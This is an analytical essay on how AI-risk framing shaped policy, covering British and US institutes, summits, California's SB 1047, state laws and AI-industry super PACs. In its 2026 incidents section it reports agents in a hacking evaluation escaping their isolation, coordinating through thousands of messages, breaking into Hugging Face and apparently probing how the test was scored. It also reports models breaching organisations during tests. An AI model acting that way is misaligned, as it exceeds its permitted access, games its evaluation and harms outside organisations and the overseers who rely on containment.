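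The change was especially quick in Britain. In March 2023 the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and stressed innovation. Eight weeks later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Punching Up (2023), a satirical site at the University of Sheffield, was already calling the white paper out of date. A post on Inforrm, a media law blog, said the warnings seemed to have "jolted" a pro-technology prime minister into action. In November he hosted the AI Safety Summit. Officials behind that summit and the G7's parallel Hiroshima process described frontier AI as a turning point in human history, according to the EUI, a university in Florence.

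Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The order of events fits this explanation. But Sunak also had his own reasons to accept that framing. He wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, a role it could hardly claim through good innovation policy. The change was also limited. Britain gained a summit and an institute, but the government still relied on existing regulators and passed no law on frontier models.

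Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decisions, thinks the AI industry gained most from the change. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which fought regulation by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talked about a distant catastrophe to make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and to present themselves as the only people able to control their systems. He cites official documents from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 that did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction.

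Kayser-Bril is right that the official language changed quickly, and von der Leyen's speech is a clear case of borrowing, but his history is less reliable. The White House's October 2016 report raised the possibility that superintelligent machines would leave humans extinct, then advised that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy. Officials had therefore heard the warning before 2023 and set it aside. Kayser-Bril also attributes the May 2023 sentence to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but hundreds of academics also signed it.

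A bigger problem with his account of the industry's motives is that if the companies wanted to divert Europe from regulating them, they had little success. Negotiators agreed that December to add duties for general-purpose models and kept the high-risk categories. Von der Leyen did later try to weaken the AI Act, but the Commission did not propose its Omnibus until November 2025, when she and other leaders were talking about competitiveness far more than extinction.

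This first replacement is a problem for the first-mover argument. Researchers on bias and accountability had reached officials earlier and supplied much of the vocabulary officials used, yet a rival description overtook theirs within months. The people worried about extinction reached most officials late, but they had developed their ideas over many years, largely without official interest, and had an explanation of ChatGPT's success ready for anyone who found it alarming.

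### From safety to growth

The extinction frame then lost ground almost as quickly. Four international summits and a G7 meeting produced the texts in the table below.

| Meeting | Who endorsed the text | What it emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders' declaration) | Safety, innovation and inclusion as related goals |
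| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or UK | Access, sustainability and openness, with safety as one aim among several |
| G7 in Alberta, June 2025 | The G7 leaders | Prosperity, adoption by businesses and energy supply |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Access, growth and social benefit, with AI that is secure and trustworthy |

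The titles of the summits also changed, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. In Paris, three weeks after President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's statement. The main concerns in the statement were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology.

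The texts are not strictly comparable, because each host chose the theme and the signatories kept changing. Lists of signatures can also mislead. Britain refused to sign in Paris and complained that the text included too little about national security, so its objection was partly that the statement was too weak on danger. In New Delhi the United States signed a non-binding text while its delegation rejected global AI governance altogether. Counting the word "safety" is also a crude measure, but the G7's 2023 code of conduct was detailed enough to cover tests for self-replicating models, and the 2025 statement contains nothing comparable.

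Kraus attributes the change mainly to the Trump administration, but also to competition with China, industry lobbying and evidence that AI was profitable. Some Republicans had come to see "safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, because official documents used the word to cover bias and misinformation as well as weapons. The broad definition had helped different camps work together under Biden, but it gave the next administration a reason to distrust all of them.

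France changed its position before Trump's election, so he wasn't the only cause. In 2022 it had helped to introduce the early terms by proposing to extend the AI Act to general-purpose models. About eighteen months later, when it had a company to protect, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. By then Mistral, a French start-up, had raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, was warning that the Act could kill the company.

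The same event could also lead people to frame AI in opposite ways. ChatGPT frightened some people and convinced others that they were missing a chance to get rich. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, and a prominent Trump supporter called it AI's "Sputnik moment". A safety advocate could have presented R1 as proof that dangerous systems would soon be everywhere, but the Sputnik comparison suited a government already worried about China.

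Many safety policies survived this period. Kraus lists new US state laws, technical standards, joint testing between countries and an international scientific report on AI's risks. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a month and a half after the G7 omitted the word "safety".

### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The table compares the institutes before and after the changes.

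| Institute | Mandate | Staff and money | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, as "Safety" | Test advanced models; study misuse, loss of control and social harms, including bias | More than 30 technical staff by May 2024; £100 million for the taskforce it grew from | Test results, and Inspect, free software for testing models |
| UK, as "Security" | Serious risks, especially to security; new team on criminal misuse; no focus on bias or free speech | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | Tests for self-replication, a fund for alignment research, a report on trends in frontier AI |
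| US, as "Safety" | Develop tests and guidance for safe AI | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | Draft guidance on misuse; joint tests with the UK of Anthropic and OpenAI models |
| US, as CAISI | Voluntary standards; cyber, biological and chemical risks; rival countries' models; resisting foreign regulation | Funded through its parent agency, NIST | Evaluations of DeepSeek's models; work on the security of AI agents |

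Britain mostly just changed its institute's name. The institute grew and continued to study whether models could copy themselves or escape human control, which is close to the original fear, but it dropped a 2023 commitment to study bias and misinformation. The £100 million was an initial sum and the £66 million an annual one, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but they show no sign of a cut.

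The American institute, CAISI, changed more. The Commerce Department told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is normally the work of trade negotiators. Its published evaluation of DeepSeek rated the Chinese company's models below American ones, so its testing now served competition with China as well as safety. Yet CAISI kept its agreements with American developers and continued to test for cyber and biological dangers. Its staffing and budget are hard to separate from NIST's, so it is hard to tell whether it could do this work as well as before.

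In both countries, the renaming removed the older vocabulary of bias and fairness more thoroughly than it removed the concern about catastrophe. Advocates of work on bias and fairness, who had already lost ground in 2023, arguably lost the most in 2025. Advocates of work on extreme risks lost the word "safety", but most of the research they supported continued.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its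 models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

These incidents sped up a change that had already begun. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president had ordered a voluntary scheme in June for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of the models' hacking abilities. The administration had returned to the subject about a month before the Hugging Face attack, though as a matter of cybersecurity.

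On 29 September the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the controls as a way to track "model alignment" and prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, was until recently a specialist term. By 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House was using it in a public statement that set dates for the companies to appoint auditors and adopt minimum standards.

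The remedies hardly changed, though. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "self-policing" and that Vance said the administration preferred working with companies to regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that officials were considering giving the accord legal force, but by early December it was still voluntary. In October a new task force asked the president's science advisers to study "model control and accountability" alongside cyber and biological risks, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission investigated the companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned that companies might use safety to win rules that kept out competitors.

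The president also ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. Senator Sanders and ControlAI want to prohibit superintelligence. According to the order, the term captures AI's "promise" and "potential", so the president adopted the campaigners' word but gave it a positive meaning. He could change the wording only of documents that were not statutes, so every law that used "artificial intelligence" still does. This is slight evidence that terms written into law last longer than those officials currently favor.

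The United States and China also used different terms for the technology when they agreed to discuss accidents. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

Officials were discussing safety again, but more narrowly than in 2023. They talked about models that hack or help people make weapons, and much less about bias, jobs or democracy.

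### Whether the warnings mattered

While governments were still uninterested, Whittlestone suggested in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that an incident might revive their concern and that people should prepare proposals for it. In March 2026, Chatham House (2026) recommended giving the safety and security institutes formal powers in a crisis, with shutdown procedures and conditions for using them agreed beforehand. It also wanted officials to prepare ways of describing an AI crisis in terms the public would understand.

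They were right about what would happen, but that doesn't show that the preparation affected it. The accord includes audits and board committees but none of Chatham House's emergency powers. It more closely resembles the promises that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024 to test their models and publish safety frameworks. The resemblance is some evidence of early influence on the remedy, although companies generally offer to monitor themselves when a government threatens to monitor them.

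The early advocates' vocabulary was in use by the summer. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) quoted a politician named Berger as saying that companies were "racing towards superintelligence" despite admitting that it could threaten humanity. This is very close to ControlAI's argument. "Alignment" could have entered the accord more simply, through the companies that signed it, which employ hundreds of people who use the word every day.

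Early work probably contributed most clearly through the investigators. METR exists largely because people feared, years before it happened, that AI systems might act dangerously on their own. METR could examine what the agents had written to each other and describe how they cooperated. An ordinary security firm might have reported only a badly isolated test and a stolen password, and officials would then have had much less reason to think about control.

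On the other hand, the Hugging Face attack needed little interpretation, because it had a named victim and an obvious wrong, and governments already had words for hacking. An earlier case suggests that politicians choose a description that fits the facts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Warnings about loss of control were just as available then, but people directed that attack, and American politicians mostly discussed it as Chinese espionage.

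The incidents would probably have caused alarm even without early warnings. It is less likely that officials would have described them as a failure of control, or had auditors and evaluators available to name in an agreement. Several kinds of evidence could test this.

Researchers could apply the method Baumgartner and Jones used for nuclear power, coding the tone of articles and hearings on AI month by month to find when it changed. If coverage was already becoming more negative well before July, as some polls suggest, then the attack resembles Three Mile Island and mostly confirmed an existing image. If the tone was flat until July and then changed sharply, the attack caused more of the change. Even an early shift would not prove that advocates caused it, because new models were appearing throughout.

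Comparing countries would better test whether the early warnings mattered. Every government learned of the same attack at about the same time, but advocates had briefed politicians heavily in some countries and hardly at all in others. If the warnings mattered, ministers in the heavily briefed countries should have talked more about control and less about ordinary cybercrime, and sooner. If ministers used the same language everywhere, the attack alone probably explains it. Countries with many advocates also tend to have more AI companies and more press coverage, so researchers would need to match countries on both.

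Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Politicians who spoke about uncontrolled AI before that finding became public must have been drawing on something other than the facts of the case, though there may be very few such statements.

Drafts of the accord and the related correspondence could show who proposed each promise and whether the wording came from a company, an official or an outside group. An experiment would be a better way to measure the effect on ordinary people's understanding. Researchers could warn half of the participants about loss of control, wait several weeks, and then show everyone a report of a fictional break-in by AI agents. They would ask what had gone wrong, who was to blame and what the government should do. If both groups gave the same answers, that would suggest that advocates'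 influence lay much more in the institutions they built than in what they had taught people to expect.

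## How early advocacy creates opposition

Early advocates may also have given their opponents a reason to build their own institutions. In December 2024, Anton Leicht asked whether people worried about frontier AI had pushed for laws too soon. He accepted that the dangers were real, but doubted that almost two years of campaigning had made a comprehensive safety law much more likely to pass by 2028.

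### The costs of going early

Early advocacy can damage advocates' credibility. To win restrictive rules, they have to describe a vivid danger. They usually add that it may never happen, but in a short meeting officials remember the danger and forget the caveat. Leicht's example is AI-assisted bioweapons, which advocates liked to mention because officials could easily picture them. When later evidence suggested that current models gave limited help, the advocates who had relied on this example lost credibility. Leicht feared that officials would then disbelieve better-founded warnings. So far the loss of credibility doesn't seem to have been widespread or lasting, since many members of Congress took Jacob Coxon's warning seriously in September 2026.

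The burdens of a law against future harms also come before its benefits. Companies have to file reports at once, but the benefit is avoiding a disaster years later, so hardly anyone notices an improvement in their own life.

Alliances also create opposition. In Europe, safety advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. To save the Act, they had to side with a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the right, which let critics call them "decels", people who want to slow technology down. When advocates agreed with the leading AI companies about testing, other critics accused them of helping those companies keep out competitors.

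Finally, opponents who have organised once can organise again quickly. Leicht predicted that the people who fought California's SB 1047 would return for the next bill, and that they would already know each other and which arguments worked.

Leicht would have focused on expert institutions during the first policy window. Governments had set up AI safety institutes with little resistance, and the institutes' advice would carry weight once the risks became more concrete. But he recognised that the American institute was politically exposed because it was associated with President Biden's executive order. The next administration renamed it and changed its mandate.

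Leicht's argument depends on AI becoming dangerous gradually, with medium-sized harms alerting people along the way. He concedes that it is less persuasive if dangerous abilities could appear suddenly. The argument also depends on what the advocates wanted. Leicht says that if they thought 2023 was their only chance to get binding rules, they should, if anything, have pushed harder.

### The fight over SB 1047

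Leicht's clearest example was SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined two main kinds of critical harm. The first was mass casualties from weapons such as biological or nuclear ones. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers planned to train a model the bill covered.

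The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as sponsors. The committee supported the bill and thought its requirements were "not onerous". But it also described the bill as dealing with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and Leicht thought advocates should have put off laws of that kind.

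R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* likewise called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical" and the damage it would do to California's economy "all too real". Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told KQED that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that AI could make this easier.

The bill's opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and prominent researchers such as Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI, Meta and Google wrote to California lawmakers to oppose it, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California complained that it ignored imminent risks such as misinformation and discrimination. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House,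 also opposed it.

Talking to OpenAI early didn't prevent it from opposing the bill. Wiener had discussed the bill with the company before he drafted it, according to Semafor's *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*.

Opponents also labeled the bill's supporters as followers of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Several supporters had ties to the movement, and Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, dismissed a list of them with the words "EA just doing EA things." The label didn't describe the full range of supporters. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI among them, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed the bill.

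Wiener made many concessions in August 2024. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, describes them as responses to companies, academics and open-source developers. The table compares the June version of the bill with the one that passed.

| Subject | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Take reasonable care, a common standard in injury lawsuits |
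| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, supervised by a new board |
| Civil penalties | For violations in general | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Safety tests | Specify them before training | Record them before release |
| Safety documents | Send them to the new division | Publish them, with redactions |
| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | Required from 2026 |

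Most of these changes weakened the bill, although the earlier audits and the duty to publish made it stricter. The changes moved one important company, Anthropic, to cautious support, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). But Leicht noted that the loudest critics largely kept up their opposition. Someone who thinks a state should not regulate AI models at all has little reason to be satisfied with a better standard of care.

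Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it ignored whether a model was used for risky purposes and covered only the largest and most expensive models. This might give the public "a false sense of security", he argued, since smaller models could be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading, and cited the US AI Safety Institute's work as an example. An expert institution can therefore give a politician a reason to postpone a law as well as to pass one.

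Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur," and he accepted that California might have to act without Congress. He did not say that Wiener had come too early.

### What came after the veto

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and also applies regardless of how people use a model. His stated objections therefore can't fully explain the veto. He may have accepted a crude threshold in SB 53 because the duties were lighter. Having to publish an unnecessary safety plan is a small burden for a company compared with the harm a lawsuit could do.

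The defeat also changed who took part. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he recruited three experts to advise the state on AI, including Li, who had opposed the bill. According to Wiener's press release, SB 53 draws on recommendations from the group they led, which favoured a "trust, but verify" approach. Opponents would have found it harder to describe a law with this origin as the work of effective altruists.

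SB 1047 did help prepare SB 53, which kept its protection for whistleblowers and its plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. It's unclear from the two bills whether the more demanding one made the modest one look like a compromise, or whether California would never have accepted more than a transparency law, in which case Wiener might have got one in 2024 by asking for less.

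New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required companies to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in losses, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. New York modeled its final law on California's compromise, and Illinois followed with a similar law, SB 315, in 2026.

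The drafters had seen this danger. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, founded a private group chat for state legislators working on frontier AI. In Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*, he says that he and his co-sponsor removed a weakened section on audits partly because other members feared it would become the most that any later law could require. The nine members, from seven states including California and Illinois, also compared what lobbyists were telling them. Leicht had expected the industry's side to learn from the first fight, and legislators evidently learned from it too. But all nine were Democrats, which makes it easier for opponents to describe frontier AI bills as a Democratic cause.

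### How AI policy becomes partisan

*How New Issues Become Polarized* examines how early bipartisanship on AI gave way to disagreement. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators between late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They found plenty of agreement on general statements but much less on who should regulate AI, how strictly, and how risky particular uses were.

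| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The case studies suggest four things that can trigger partisan conflict.

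Advocates can create opposition by the way they define a problem. In 2019 an Idaho Republican proposed a law on the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be dangerous or fail to appear for trial. Some legislators disputed that the software was biased against any race, so he and his allies talked about the software's secrecy instead and dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

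The choice of policy tool can also divide legislators. In 2019 Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, that required employers to tell applicants if AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report the race of their applicants, and several Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement mechanism.

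Legislators also respond to who is speaking. In 2021, Colorado debated a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, while ten insurance associations opposed it or wanted radical changes. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The next year, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, only two witnesses testified against it, and more Republicans voted in favour.

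The last trigger is the policy area a bill ends up in. Republicans and Democrats have long disagreed about policing, but the facial recognition bill also covered schools, which made that disagreement less relevant.

Jacobson and colleagues warn that some of the early agreement between the parties may not have been real. Democrats could support a weak law as a first step, while Republicans supported it because it implicitly approved the use of AI and might prevent a stricter one. If so, votes from both parties for an early law don't show that both parties shared the advocates' goals.

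The survey is a weak basis for precise claims. Only 129 of 7,355 legislators replied, or about 2 per cent, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. They came from 44 states, but none came from California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all legislators. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so a figure of 50 per cent for that group would have a margin of error of roughly 15 points even if they were a random sample. The case studies include only bills that passed, which leaves out any that failed because of partisan conflict. The study also predates nearly all legislation on frontier models, and none of the legislators in it were voting on extinction risk.

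Its findings still suggest a different explanation from Leicht's. AI laws became partisan as they grew more specific, touched on disputes the parties already had and attracted better-organised lobbyists. Waiting will not help an advocate avoid any of this. Early advocates may also have faced weaker opponents. In Colorado, the two witnesses against the facial recognition bill came from a trade association and Clearview AI, a young company with little experience of lobbying.

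### The White House and HB 286

Utah's HB 286 had most of the features that Jacobson and colleagues associate with agreement. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, sponsored it in a Republican state. The bill relied on published plans and incident reports, and part of it dealt with protecting children. It cleared a House committee without dissent.

On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah AI bill and considered it "unfixable", Broadband Breakfast reports. The bill died in the Senate. Its duties were modest, but the administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all.

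In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an advocate blames the setbacks of 2022 to 2024 partly on measures that only one party supported, such as Biden's executive order. He thinks advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. Support from both parties might have made the order harder to revoke, but in Utah a Republican sponsor couldn't save a bill that the Republican White House opposed.

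Fiefia's political career survived his opposition to the White House. In June he challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary and won 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Voters may have had other reasons to prefer him, but such a large win makes it unlikely that the fight over HB 286 hurt him much.

### The AI industry's super PACs

On the same day in June, Bores lost a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. His main opponent in the AI industry was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The network's largest donors were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and it supports a single federal framework to replace state rules. As Leicht had predicted, opponents of SB 1047 had returned, now with much more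 money.

Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Leading the Future seems to have been copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 as a warning to others. Bores said the spending against him would deter other legislators from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

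An early advertisement also revived the old labels by claiming that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, were backing Bores. Popular Information found this inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had once funded effective altruist groups, but that connection was more than three years out of date. The advertisement's use of it is good evidence for Leicht's point about labels.

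Bores's defeat is weaker evidence that the money worked. He lost by 39 per cent to 35. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, but safety-minded super PACs spent more than $19 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, was endorsed by the retiring congressman and had at least $10 million in support from the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, so outside spending on the two sides was about equal. Transformer suggests that the attacks may have helped Bores by making him famous, and notes that his chances on a prediction market rose from 10 per cent in November to 31 per cent the day before the vote. But Lasher's chances also rose, from 61 to 68 per cent, so Bores was probably gaining mostly from the other candidates.

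The attacks helped the other side raise money. Public First, a network that supports stricter rules and has received much of its money from Anthropic, says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. The win rates are hard to compare because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. Public First's winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law.

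Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. After the Bores race, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to the group because OpenAI employees protested, though he had already given that much earlier in the year.

The general election was a poor test of either network because both largely stopped supporting candidates directly after the primaries (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*). One exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on a Republican who lost. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, voters were angry about high prices and the war in Iran as well as the technology industry.

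If Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from regulation, it had not succeeded by autumn. Less than three months after Bores lost, dozens of members of Congress were promoting AI proposals. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would be more afraid of voters than of the industry's money. He works for a progressive advocacy group that wants this to be true, but the exit polls make his prediction plausible.

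### Whether opposition would have formed anyway

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longstanding critic of what she calls AI panic, blames the advocates more than Leicht does. In Techdirt's *2024*, she argues that their doomsday warnings in 2023 went too far and caused the backlash the following year. Many of SB 1047's critics did object to such warnings. But Google's letter was about liability and vague definitions, and a company worried about lawsuits would presumably have opposed those provisions whatever reason a legislator gave for them.

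The example of the cryptocurrency industry also suggests that opposition would have come even without early advocacy. That industry built a larger political operation than the AI industry's, spending $166 million on the 2026 elections, although few people had warned that cryptocurrency could cause human extinction. Rich industries that face regulation tend to organise against it. If the AI industry would have done so anyway, early advocates had more effect on when it organised than on whether it did.

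The date could still matter, because the industry first fought a frontier AI bill in 2024 and so had two years to find donors and hire staff before voters became seriously worried. If Wiener had introduced his bill after the hacks of 2026, he would have met a less experienced opposition and a more sympathetic public. But he would also have had no earlier law to build on, and Bores's group and Public First might not have existed to help him. In arguing for waiting, Leicht counts the opponents' experience against early action but doesn't give similar weight to the experience that supporters gained.

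OpenAI fought SB 1047, but in September 2026 it endorsed California bills it had once declined to back, which shows that a company's opposition can soften. The endorsement came after the Hugging Face attack, which is a more obvious explanation for the change than anything advocates said in 2024. It is unclear how far OpenAI has changed, because its president remained one of the biggest donors to a network that opposes state regulation.

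Leading the Future plans to keep spending in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. As the group's spokesman hinted after the midterms, the Senate's 60-vote rule favours a bill's opponents, who could lose a lot of public support and still find the 41 senators they need to block it.
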